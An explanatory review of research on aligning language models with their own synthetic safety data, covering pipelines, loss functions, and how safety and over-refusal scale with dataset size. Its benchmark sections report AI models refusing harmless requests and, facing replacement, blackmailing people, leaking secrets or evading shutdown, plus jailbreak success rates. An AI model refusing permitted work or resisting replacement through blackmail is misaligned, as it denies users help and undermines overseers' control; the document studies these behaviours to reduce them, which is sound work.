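# Aligning language models on their own synthetic data: diminishing returns, overfitting and bias amplification

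## How a model makes and learns from its own alignment data

Alignment is the stage of training that turns a raw language model into an assistant that helps with ordinary requests and declines dangerous ones. At first, people supplied the examples of good behaviour needed for this stage by writing them or by marking the better of two answers. Developers now get many of these examples from language models, often from the model they are about to train. Self-synthesised alignment data means training examples whose prompts, responses or labels come from the model that will be trained on them.

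Price is the most obvious reason for the change from human to model-made preference data. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) estimates that one human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while model-made preference data has little noise but a lot of bias. This difference matters more in large datasets, because random noise tends to average out as a dataset grows and consistent bias does not.

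### The pipeline

The first step is to gather prompts. A safety dataset needs harmful requests, and usually includes harmless ones so that the model stays helpful. The model can write these requests itself, typically after seeing a few examples, or developers can take them from an existing collection.

Next, the model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so the same prompt can yield a safe answer on one try and an unsafe answer on the next. Developers often add an instruction to steer the answers in the direction they want.

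Some of these answers will be bad, so a model called a judge scores or ranks them. It may discard the unsafe ones, or compare two answers to the same prompt and mark one as preferred. The judge can be a separate classifier or the model being trained. A model that judges its own answers may show self-preference, the tendency to rate them higher than they deserve.

The developers then train the model on the remaining data, using a loss function and settings they choose, and test it on requests that were not in the training data. The test requests and the graders nearly always come from outside the model. A round is one cycle of generating data, filtering or labelling it, and training on it.

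Methods vary widely in how much of this work the model does itself. In SAO (Self-Alignment Optimization), the model writes the prompts, the responses and the preference labels. In ThinkSafe, which Lee, Park and colleagues describe in *THINKSAFE* (2026), the model writes the responses, but the prompts and the filter come from elsewhere. SafeChain, one of the methods they compare it with, trains small models on responses from DeepSeek-R1, a model with 685 billion parameters. This data is also synthetic, but a different model made it, and its effects on the small models may differ for that reason alone.

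The literature does not always distinguish these cases. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as self-improving if its learning loop runs without continuing human supervision, even if outside teachers, verifiers or reward models take part. A system given this label may therefore have learned from data it did not write.

The approach goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the company Anthropic. The researchers started with a model that human feedback had made helpful but not harmless. They had it answer a harmful request, criticise its answer in the light of one of 16 written principles, and rewrite it, and they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites. In a second stage, a language model compared pairs of answers for harmlessness, and these comparisons helped determine the reward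 for reinforcement learning. People still supplied the principles, 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful prompts used for the rewrites (a model wrote the rest), and 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues also found that over-trained models could become harsh, or put stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" into most of their answers to harmful prompts.

### Two ways of learning from the data

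Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given responses token by token. For a single example the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the response, which has $T$ tokens. The token at position $t$ is $y_t$, the response tokens before it are $y_{<t}$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns when its weights are $\theta$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower this sum, averaged over the dataset. A token adds almost nothing to the loss if the model gave it a high probability, and a lot if the probability was low. The sum covers only the response tokens. As Lambert explains, developers mask out the prompt so that the model learns to answer requests rather than write them.

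SFT has only responses to copy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses responses to avoid: it trains on pairs, making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived its loss, which for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

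The preferred response is $y_w$ (the winner) and the rejected one is $y_l$ (the loser). $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. Each fraction measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of a response compared with that copy. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive number that the developers set.

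The parameter $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the reference, with a smaller $\beta$ allowing more drift. At the start the two models are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser, the loss with $\beta = 1$ drops to 0.22, leaving little to gain from moving further. With $\beta = 0.1$ the same change lowers it only to 0.63, so training keeps pushing the model away from the reference.

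The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. It can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further, and Lambert reports that this often happens in practice. The loss also doesn't depend on who chose the preferred response. Rafailov and colleagues had human labels in mind, but DPO fits a model's labels just as closely, including the mistakes.

### ThinkSafe as a worked example

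Lee and colleagues designed ThinkSafe for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Training models to reason this way makes them better at mathematics but can weaken their earlier safety training. Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, gave harmful responses to 38% of HarmBench, a standard collection of dangerous requests.

Lee and colleagues suspected that such a model can still recognise a harmful request even when it complies. They took harmful and harmless prompts from the SafeChain dataset and put this instruction before each harmful one: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." A frozen copy of the model, the student, then produced a chain of thought and a refusal. It answered the harmless prompts without the instruction. Lee and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier from Meta, to remove responses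 it classified as unsafe. For harmful prompts, this removed only 0.2% to 4.8% of the Qwen3 models' responses, but nearly 13% of the smallest DeepSeek model's.

In the last step, the researchers trained the student with SFT on the surviving responses but left out the instruction, so the student learned to respond that way without being told to. On Qwen3-4B, the rate of harmful responses on HarmBench fell from 38.2% to 9.6%, and average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 74.5% to 77.2%.

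The instruction is essential. Lee and colleagues also tried sampling five responses per prompt without it, keeping a prompt only if the guard passed all five. A prompt that the student handles safely half the time passes this test about 3% of the time, so the remaining data is mostly prompts the student already handled safely. They measured the results with a "safety average" that combines three harmful-response rates with over-refusal (lower is better). On Qwen3-8B, training on this data raised the average from 19.6% to 21.3%, while ThinkSafe lowered it to 4.5%.

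Why not borrow refusals from a larger and safer teacher? The argument against it uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Take any source of responses that all pass the filter, and call its distribution $r$. Lee and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = -\log \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}^{+})$$

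where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original student, $\alpha$ is the share of its own responses that pass the filter, and $p_{\text{ref}}^{+}$ is the student's distribution restricted to those passing responses. The term $-\log \alpha$ is the price of becoming safe, and every source of data pays it. The final term is an extra disturbance. It is zero when the responses follow the student's own filtered distribution and positive for anything else, including the refusals of an excellent teacher who words things differently.

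ThinkSafe avoids the extra term in its answers to harmless prompts but not in its refusals, because the refusal instruction changes how the student writes and so moves the refusals away from $p_{\text{ref}}^{+}$. The theorem gives ThinkSafe the advantage only if, averaged over both kinds of prompt, the instruction shifts the targets less than a teacher would, and that has to be tested by experiment.

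The indirect evidence is favourable. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and a score of 1 means the text is perfectly predictable. For Qwen3-1.7B, the ThinkSafe data had a perplexity of 1.55, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples with reasoning from a larger teacher. But repetitive refusals would also score low, so perplexity does not measure the disturbance alone. A swap between two models of similar size gives stronger evidence. When Qwen3-1.7B trained on steered refusals from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, its reasoning score dropped by 22.6 percentage points.

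Self-generated data does not always outperform teacher data. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, STAR-1, which uses teacher data, had a better safety average than the self-generated ThinkSafe data (13.6% against 19.1%, where lower is better), but its reasoning score was three points lower. On Qwen3-8B, the models trained on teacher data reasoned about as well as the one trained on its own data. Lee and colleagues themselves say that the data's closeness to the student model does not determine how well the student performs after training.

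ThinkSafe assumes that the student has latent safety knowledge from earlier training, a limitation that applies to much of this field. A base model without that knowledge may have no sound refusals to draw out and might need a teacher first.

The filter also limits how well the method can work, because unsafe responses that the guard misses end up in the training data. In these experiments, Llama-Guard-3 both filtered the data and graded the harmful-response tests, so the tests could miss the same kinds of unsafe responses as the filter. Filtering with WildGuard instead hardly changed the results, which is somewhat reassuring, although both guards could miss the same kinds of responses.

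Finally, the frozen copy generates the dataset only once, so the examples resemble the student's current behaviour less and less as its weights change. This disadvantage was small in the one direct comparison. On Qwen3-0.6B, a method that drew fresh responses from the changing student throughout training reached a safety average of 28.9%, against 29.7% for ThinkSafe, and scored about two points higher on reasoning. It took 37 hours of training, while ThinkSafe took three hours for generation and training combined.

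### Measuring safety and over-refusal

A safety score is the share of harmful test requests that a model handles safely. Many papers instead report an attack success rate or an unsafe-response rate, where lower is better. Both kinds of score depend on which requests the testers chose and on the grader, which today is usually another model.

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. The usual test is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke. There are 25 prompts of each of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games and questions about history. Another 200 prompts are unsafe counterparts made with small edits, such as changing killing a Python process to killing a person.

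The original human graders separated full refusals from partial ones, in which a model objects and then answers anyway. Counting partial refusals can raise the reported refusal rate considerably. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%.

Neither score means much alone. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score and is, in the words of Röttger and colleagues, "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". A model that complies with everything has no over-refusal at all. Real models come close to both extremes. An early Mistral model refused almost none of the safe prompts, and it also complied with the most unsafe ones. The results that Lee and colleagues report for Qwen3-0.6B, their smallest model, show how misleading one column can be:

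| Training data | Harmful responses, HarmBench | Harmful responses, StrongReject | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.4% | 66.5% | 5.2% |
| DirectRefusal | 43.9% | 11.8% | 83.6% |
| SafeChain | 58.6% | 72.8% | 0.0% |
| ThinkSafe | 40.4% | 33.9% | 6.4% |

DirectRefusal teaches the model to refuse immediately with a fixed line instead of reasoning. It clearly scores best on StrongReject, another set of harmful requests, but it also refuses five in six harmless prompts. SafeChain has a perfect over-refusal score, but it answers more of the StrongReject requests harmfully than the original model did. Averages can hide this trade-off. DirectRefusal's safety average on this model is 43.9%, slightly better than the original model's 48.2% (lower is better), because the average combines three measures of harm with only one of over-refusal.

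Small changes in XSTest scores also call for caution, because each of the 250 safe prompts accounts for 0.4 percentage points. On Qwen3-4B, ThinkSafe raised over-refusal from 0.8% to 2.8%, a difference of five prompts.

All these figures describe a single round of training at the dataset size the researchers used, and they leave two questions open. The first is how safety and over-refusal change as the same model produces more examples for one round. The second is what happens over repeated rounds, where each round builds on the one before, as Yang and colleagues require in their definition of self-improvement. Once the trained model writes or judges the next round's data, an error it has learned can reappear as a training example. Adding more examples within one round cannot show whether that error will then grow or fade.

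## How safety scores change as the dataset grows

To find out how much the quantity of alignment data matters, researchers train copies of the same model on increasingly large portions of one dataset and test each copy. The score usually rises quickly at first and then shows diminishing returns, with each further example adding less than earlier ones did. Returns can diminish steeply for a long time without the score reaching a plateau, where further examples add nothing measurable.

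These experiments have two weaknesses. Researchers normally fix the number of passes over the data, so a model trained on twice as many examples also gets twice as many weight updates, and the results can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training. Most researchers also publish only one result per dataset size, so a difference of a point or two may be chance variation between training runs.

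### Data the model makes itself

The most complete safety experiment on entirely self-generated data is *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, October 2026). Qwen 3.6-27B, a reasoning model with 27 billion parameters, wrote its own training tasks, answered them and judged the answers. People supplied a Model Spec, which describes how the model should behave and why, and a list of 12 subject areas, such as health and education. They also described three sources of danger: malicious users, instructions planted in outside material, and misaligned goals in the model itself.

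The model wrote 935 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned way to act. It then turned each scenario into a pair of tasks that differ in one key fact, such as whether someone has authorised an action, so that the right behaviour differs too. It also wrote a rubric (a checklist for grading answers) for every task.

The model checked its own work before a pair could enter the dataset. A good sample answer had to pass the rubric and bad ones had to fail it. The rubric had to agree with the Model Spec. The pair had to be hard enough that at least one fresh answer failed an item on its rubric. When a check failed, the model received feedback and revised the tasks.

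The model was given the Model Spec and generated 16 answers to each prompt. It then judged the answers, discarding any that broke a section of the Spec and keeping the remaining answer with the best rubric score. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on the kept answers, including the reasoning, without the Spec in front of the prompt.

To test the effect of dataset size, Zhang and colleagues kept the scenarios and training settings fixed and varied how many times the model wrote tasks from each scenario. Eight runs per scenario produced 7,137 pairs, or 14,274 prompts, so one run per scenario would give roughly 1,800 prompts. Each smaller dataset was a subset of the next, and every model trained for one pass over its data.

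Three benchmarks tested the models on situations unlike the training data, which contained only single exchanges. In Agentic Misalignment, the model controls an email account and learns that it faces replacement, and the score is how often it blackmails someone, leaks secrets or lets someone die. AgentHarm measures how far a model carries out harmful tasks with software tools. InstrumentalEval measures how often a model pursues goals such as evading shutdown. Lower scores are better on all three.

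| Task-writing runs per scenario | Agentic Misalignment, average | Blackmail scenario alone | AgentHarm, harmful tasks | InstrumentalEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 79.1 | 92.3 | 22.6 | 56.6 |
| 1 | 9.8 | 21.7 | 16.0 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 16.3 | 17.1 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 8.7 | 15.9 | 17.1 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 9.0 | 14.8 | 19.7 |

The smallest dataset produced most of the improvement on every benchmark. A second run per scenario still helped on Agentic Misalignment, but further runs made no clear difference. The small rise from 1.1 to 3.8 comes mostly from the blackmail scenario, and it may be noise because there is only one figure for each dataset size.

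How the model wrote the prompts mattered at least as much as how many it wrote. In a comparison run, Qwen wrote 14,976 prompts without scenarios, rubrics or checks, and was trained on one Spec-guided answer to each. Its Agentic Misalignment rate was 11.6%, slightly worse than the 9.8% it reached with about 1,800 SIGMA prompts. Some of the difference may come from the answers rather than the prompts, since SIGMA picks the best of 16 answers.

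Zhang and colleagues also tested the checking step, using a version of SIGMA that replaces fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and takes the model's own grades as the reward. They trained instead on the first correctly formatted draft of every task, before any feedback. The Agentic Misalignment rate rose from 9.0% to 20.3%. The whole increase came from blackmail, which rose from 26.7% to 61.0%, while leaking stayed at zero and the rate in the lethal scenario stayed close to zero. On AgentHarm, the harm score was slightly lower without the checks (14.4 against 14.9), although the model also completed fewer of the harmless tasks. The evidence for self-checking therefore comes largely from the blackmail scenario, with some support from InstrumentalEval, where the rate rose from 28.9% to 35.5% without the checks.

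A year earlier, *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how dataset size affects SAO, which also trains a model on data it generates itself. The test measured chat quality, so it provides no direct evidence about safety. Gemma-2-9B-it, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google, wrote one question for each persona in a random sample from Persona-Hub, an outside collection of character descriptions. It then answered each question twice and chose the better answer. The researchers trained it for one pass over the data with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length.

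Yin and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to one from GPT-4-Turbo. For the size test, the judge was Qwen2-72B-Instruct. The raw win rate rose from 39% to 74% with 10,000 examples, then stayed near 72% on larger datasets of up to 60,000. They concluded that performance saturates after 10,000 examples.

The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' preference for long answers, rose from 56.5% to about 70% with 10,000 examples and to 76% with 60,000. The last 50,000 examples raised this score by nearly six points, although they produced no gain on another metric.

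The two metrics also gave different results for a second round, in which Yin and colleagues had the improved model write and judge new data and then trained it again. The raw win rate rose from 74.1% to 86.5%, but the length-controlled rate reached only 74.1%, lower than after a single round with 60,000 examples. Much of the second round's apparent gain may therefore come from longer answers.

Yin and colleagues also separated the model's role in writing answers from its role in judging them. Gemma wrote all the prompts, and either Gemma or LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct wrote or judged the answers. They then trained Gemma on the resulting data.

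| Who wrote the answers | Who judged them | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 56.5% | 39.3% |
| Gemma | Gemma | 70.3% | 74.1% |
| LLaMA | Gemma | 67.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemma | LLaMA | 58.4% | 34.4% |
| LLaMA | LLaMA | 59.3% | 34.4% |

Changing the model that wrote the answers lowered the score by a few points at most, while changing the model that judged them removed nearly all of the gain. A stronger judge did not always help, since labels from GPT-4o gave a length-controlled rate of 63.4%, compared with 70.3% from Gemma's own labels. Here, adding more answers could not make up for worse labels.

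### Self-made answers to borrowed prompts

ThinkSafe takes its prompts from SafeChain, so its data is partly self-made and partly from outside. The same is true of OPSA, which *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared with ThinkSafe on the same prompts.

ThinkSafe trains on a fixed dataset, whereas in OPSA the student model generates a new answer at each training step, with no special instruction. A frozen copy of the original model then processes the same prompt and answer, preceded by an instruction to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. At each token, training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the copy's by lowering the KL divergence between them.

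Fu and colleagues trained two small models with both methods on 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of SafeChain, with all other settings fixed and one random seed. They combined three harmful-response rates and two over-refusal rates into a safety score where 100 is perfect. OPSA scored higher at every dataset size, by an average of 6.6 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 7.6 on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. With 10% of the data, it led by 8.3 and 5.5 points, respectively.

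Fu and colleagues conclude that OPSA is insensitive to data size, but a steady lead over another method doesn't establish that, because both methods' scores could be rising as the dataset grows. The dataset sizes are also somewhat unclear, since one appendix gives them as percentages of SafeChain and another as 96 to 960 harmful prompts with equal numbers of harmless ones.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence on quantity. To compare refusal instructions, they trained models with OPSA on only 96 harmful prompts and between 96 and 960 harmless ones. With the instruction they also used for their main results, the average safety scores compare as follows:

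| Model | Original | 96 harmful prompts | All 40,000 SafeChain prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.8 | 84.4 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.4 | 88.4 | 92.9 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 55.8 | 73.0 | 78.1 |

Datasets of about a thousand prompts or fewer produced between 77% and 87% of the improvement that 40,000 prompts did. For the small datasets, Fu and colleagues reported the checkpoint that scored best on these same tests, which slightly inflates the figures. Even so, the first hundred harmful prompts raised the scores far more than the thousands that followed.

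### Data from other sources

The clearest table of safety scores by dataset size comes from *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 53,101 requests that combine text with an image, for training models that take images as input. Many of the images come in pairs, so that the same question is safe with one picture and unsafe with the other. Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model than the one being trained, wrote the questions, and an image-editing model altered pictures from existing collections, so the trained model did not make the dataset itself.

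Nine vision-language models each answered every request. Two specially trained reward models then scored the answers for harmlessness and helpfulness, and the best answer became the preferred response. At most one of the nine can be the model being trained, so the vast majority of the data comes from other models.

Wu and colleagues varied the dataset size only in the last stage of training. They first fine-tuned the model on 20,000 examples, then trained it on different numbers of preference pairs for one pass, using DPO and an added loss that compares the paired images. The model was presumably Qwen2-VL-7B, because the score on the full dataset matches the one they report for that model. Fine-tuning had already raised its average safety score over eight benchmarks from 71.5% to 87.1%, so the curve starts well above the original model's score.

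The third column below gives the change in the safety score, in percentage points, for each thousand examples added since the row above.

| Preference examples | Safety score | Gain per 1,000 examples | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87.90% | – | 4.06% |
| 5,000 | 91.35% | 0.86 | 5.01% |
| 10,000 | 93.21% | 0.37 | 7.02% |
| 20,000 | 95.85% | 0.26 | 8.86% |
| 30,000 | 96.73% | 0.09 | 8.46% |
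| 50,000 | 96.40% | −0.02 | 7.21% |
| 53,101 | 96.89% | 0.16 | 6.26% |

Between 1,000 and 20,000 examples, the average marginal gain was

$$\frac{95.85 - 87.90}{20 - 1} \approx 0.42$$

points per thousand examples. Between 20,000 and 30,000 it was

$$\frac{96.73 - 95.85}{30 - 20} \approx 0.09.$$

Gaining one more point of safety takes about 2,400 examples at the earlier rate and about 11,000 at the later rate. Wu and colleagues place the change at 20,000 examples, but the gain had been shrinking from the start. The 0.16 in the last row is weak evidence of a recovery because it comes from a half-point difference over only 3,101 examples. Over-refusal, by contrast, rose until 20,000 examples and then fell.

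In text-only models the flattening can come much earlier. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, trained an eight-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 600 to 1,800 examples from TRIDENT-Edge, a synthetic collection of harmful requests, varied by using personas, with safe responses. They had built the model for this study by teaching a base model to follow instructions, without any safety training, so it cannot have written the data.

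Li and colleagues kept the settings fixed and tested each version of the model on 2,000 other prompts from TRIDENT-Edge. The share of unsafe responses fell from 2.75% with 600 training examples to 1.00% with 1,000, and then to 0.70% with both 1,600 and 1,800. The last 800 examples therefore led to only six fewer unsafe responses. This is an easy test because the training and test prompts come from the same source, so a model can do well by learning what TRIDENT-Edge requests look like. Li and colleagues cite an earlier project, Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, in which a small amount of safety data also made models much safer.

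The curve looks very different on PKU-SafeRLHF, an existing preference dataset based on human judgements. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO on 100 to 63,094 of its pairs. They measured how often harmful requests succeeded when the prompt also told the model not to use refusal phrases. They used the same training recipe at every size, with three seeds at 100 and 200 pairs and one run at each larger size.

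The attack success rate, or how often the model complied, was 34.9% for the untrained model, 31.4% with 1,000 pairs, 19.8% with 10,000 and 9.9% with the full dataset. It fell at every step from 200 pairs upwards without reaching a plateau, but returns diminished sharply. The rate fell by 5.1 percentage points between 1,000 and 2,000 pairs, but by only 0.1 points per thousand over the last 23,000 pairs.

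Guan and colleagues then repeated the test on 5,406 filtered pairs, each with one clearly safe and one clearly unsafe response. Training on these pairs lowered the attack success rate to 0.3%, far below the rate reached with nearly twelve times as much unfiltered data and more weight updates. Safety seems to have improved slowly on the full dataset because many of its pairs only weakly distinguish safe from unsafe behaviour. However, training on the filtered pairs also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts from 47.6% to 69.2%.

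### Why the scores level off

When a model already handles 97% of a benchmark's harmful requests safely, more data can raise its score by at most three points. This limit explains part of the ContraSafe-VL curve. After training on the full dataset, Qwen2-VL-7B scored above 96% on seven of the eight benchmarks. The eighth, a set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), accounted for about 60% of the gap between the model's average score and 100%.

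Measuring the share of remaining unsafe answers removed rather than the points gained corrects for the ceiling effect. Doubling the ContraSafe-VL data from 5,000 to 10,000 examples removed 22% of the remaining unsafe answers, and doubling it again to 20,000 removed 39%. Returns by this measure were still growing while the gain in points was shrinking, so the ceiling exaggerates the early slowdown. The next 33,000 examples removed only 25%, a slowdown on both measures that the ceiling does not fully explain.

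Other results level off far from the best possible score. In the SIGMA experiment, the harm score on AgentHarm stayed between 14.8 and 16.3, though it could have fallen much further. SAO's raw win rate stayed near 72% as the first round's dataset grew, but a second round raised it to 86%. Li and colleagues found an even clearer case with WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 examples built from jailbreak tactics seen in real user logs. Qwen3.5-9B-Base averaged 89.8% across six safety tests after training on a random 2,400 of these examples, and 89.9% after training on the full dataset.

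Another possible cause is that new examples repeat old ones. A model that writes its own data draws every example from the same distribution, so common kinds of request appear early and often. If one kind makes up a thousandth of what the model writes, the chance that it is missing from $n$ examples is $0.999^n$, which is 37% for 1,000 examples and 0.7% for 5,000. After 5,000 examples, nearly everything the model writes is a variation on an earlier example, and only very rare kinds of request are still missing.

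This kind of repetition is likely in SIGMA's size test, because every additional task starts from one of the same 935 scenarios. The results were flat when the model reused its scenarios, but adding new ones might have helped more.

Exact repetition cannot explain the SAO plateau, because each persona produced one question and only 0.7% of the prompts were repeats. When Yin and colleagues dropped the personas, 45.7% of the prompts were repeats and the win rate with 10,000 examples fell from 72.3% to 62.5%, so repetition does harm. But prompts from UltraFeedback, an outside dataset, included no repeats and gave a win rate of only 55.8%. Yin and colleagues suspect that these prompts included mathematics and reasoning problems that the model could not judge well.

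A more direct test keeps the number of examples fixed and changes their variety. Li and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, to find which safety-related features each prompt activates. They then picked 1,200 prompts from another part of TRIDENT to cover as many of these features as possible for their length. Averaged over six tests, models trained on this selection gave unsafe responses 8.9% of the time, compared with 13.1% for models trained on a random selection. Variety can therefore substitute for quantity. But this measure of variety is imperfect, because models trained on prompts chosen to cover as few features as possible did about as well as those trained on random ones (13.2%).

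Li and colleagues also compared random samples of 2,400 TRIDENT-Edge examples with the full 19,000. With the full set, the LLaMA model's average safety score rose only from 97.7% to 98.0%. This could be because most of the extra examples were redundant, but the score was also already close to the maximum. Qwen3.5-9B-Base had more room to improve, and its score rose from 94.9% to 97.3%. So the extra examples were not all redundant, and how much they helped depended on the model.

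The last explanation is that the model may already be able to respond safely and only need to do so by default. A few examples may be enough for that, whereas more examples should keep helping for some time if training has to teach a new skill. Lee and colleagues built ThinkSafe on this idea, and the OPSA results with 96 harmful prompts fit it well.

Fu and colleagues ran a more specific test. Before training, they measured how often each refusal instruction turned an unsafe answer into a safe one, which they call the teacher flip rate. They then trained models on the same 96 harmful prompts with three different instructions. For Qwen3-0.6B, a weak instruction flipped 11% of answers, and the trained model still responded harmfully to 73% of HarmBench requests. The strongest instruction flipped 77.5%, and the trained model responded harmfully to 5%. The order was the same in all three models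 they tested. Some connection is expected, because OPSA trains the student to imitate the instructed copy, and a weak instruction gives it less to learn. But the difference was large even though the number of harmful prompts stayed the same, which supports the view that training brings out behaviour the model can already produce.

The change the model has to learn also appears to be small. Fu and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of Qwen3-0.6B with and without the refusal instruction. The difference peaked within the first ten tokens of the response and faded after about 30 tokens. If the decision to comply or refuse depends mostly on how an answer begins, a model may need few examples to change that decision.

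SIGMA offers similar evidence from a larger model. In a pilot test on the directly written prompts, Zhang and colleagues found that every answer Qwen wrote with the Model Spec in its context already passed the judge. The judge was also Qwen, which weakens the result, but the model evidently did not need thousands of examples to learn what the Spec required. Fine-tuning only had to teach it to behave the same way without the Spec.

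With PKU-SafeRLHF, the attack success rate kept falling as the dataset grew to 63,094 pairs, which is the main counterevidence. The filtered pairs suggest that the difficulty came from unclear examples rather than from how much the model had to learn. This is not conclusive, because clearer examples would also help a model learn a new skill faster.

If training mostly draws out existing behaviour, the limit should depend on the model and the instruction, and adding prompts should not remove it. The results for R1-Distill-1.5B fit that prediction. The strongest instruction flipped only 54% of its answers, and it still responded harmfully to 25% of HarmBench requests after OPSA training on all 40,000 prompts. Qwen3-0.6B is smaller but had a flip rate of 77.5%, and it responded harmfully to only 4.4% of requests after training on the same data.

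## How over-refusal changes as refusal data is added

A model trained to refuse harmful requests often starts refusing some harmless ones too, and adding refusal examples can make this worse. But "more refusal data" can mean two things. The count is the number of refusal examples in the training set. The share is the fraction of the training set that they make up:

$$\text{share} = \frac{n}{n+m}$$

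Here $n$ is the number of refusals and $m$ is the number of other examples, such as answers to ordinary questions. Adding refusals to a fixed set of other data raises both their number and their share of the dataset. Adding other data lowers only the share, and adding both kinds in their existing proportion raises only the number.

If over-refusal depends on the share of refusals in the training data, developers can keep all their refusals and reduce it by adding harmless examples. If it depends on the number of refusals, they have to remove some and may lose some safety.

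### Adding refusals to a fixed set of ordinary data

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of how the amount of safety data affects a model. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 20,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. The harmful requests came from Anthropic's records of people trying to provoke bad answers from a model. GPT-3.5 turned these into instructions and wrote safe responses, most of them refusals, so none of the safety data was written by LLaMA itself.

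Without any safety examples, the model gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 100 safety examples made its responses less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 made them substantially less harmful. With 2,000, however, more than half of its responses to 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest showed "exaggerated safety", the researchers' term for over-refusal. Scores on standard tests of general ability hardly changed, so those tests would not have revealed the over-refusal.

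The general data stayed at 20,000 examples, so increasing the safety examples from 100 to 2,000 also raised their share of the training data from 0.5% to 9.1%. The experiment therefore can't show whether their number or their share caused the over-refusal. Bianchi and colleagues suspected a third factor, that the training data had too few examples like those in XSTest.

Two years later, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, took 50 to 1,000 examples from the same safety dataset and again added them to 20,000 Alpaca instructions, this time to train Llama 2 7B. With randomly chosen examples, the attack success rate on SALAD-Bench, a collection of harmful prompts, fell from about 58% without safety data to 14.4% with 250 examples, 8.7% with 500 and 7.1% with 1,000. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose noticeably as the safety data grew, so the last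 500 examples made the model only slightly safer while increasing its over-refusal.

Some of these safety examples teach over-refusal directly. Pham and colleagues used a classifier to sort the dataset and found responses that refused harmless instructions. The response to a request for research on the laws about store robberies in Kentucky began with "No" and a warning that robbery is a crime.

To avoid such examples, Pham and colleagues also selected only refusals of harmful instructions, spread evenly across kinds of harm. With 150 examples, this lowered the attack success rate to 20.4%, compared with 27.4% for a random selection. Over-refusal still increased as they added data, so mistaken refusals in the training set can't be the only cause.

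In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied safety data as a remedy for a different problem, the loss of safety when developers fine-tune a model for an unrelated task. They trained three models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and varied the proportion of safety examples they mixed in. Settings that made a model safer generally also made it refuse more of the harmless XSTest prompts. If the mathematics set stayed at its usual 7,168 examples, a higher mixing ratio again raised both the number of safety examples and their share of the training data.

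More safety data did not always make the models safer, though. A small amount of data from Aegis, an existing safety dataset, sharply reduced the attack success rate, but adding more sometimes raised it again. The models became less safe as the proportion of data from BeaverTails, another safety dataset, grew. Even one randomly chosen BeaverTails example per 100 mathematics problems raised Llama-3-8B's attack success rate from 31.0% to 67.7%, while the same amount of Aegis data lowered it to 5.4%.

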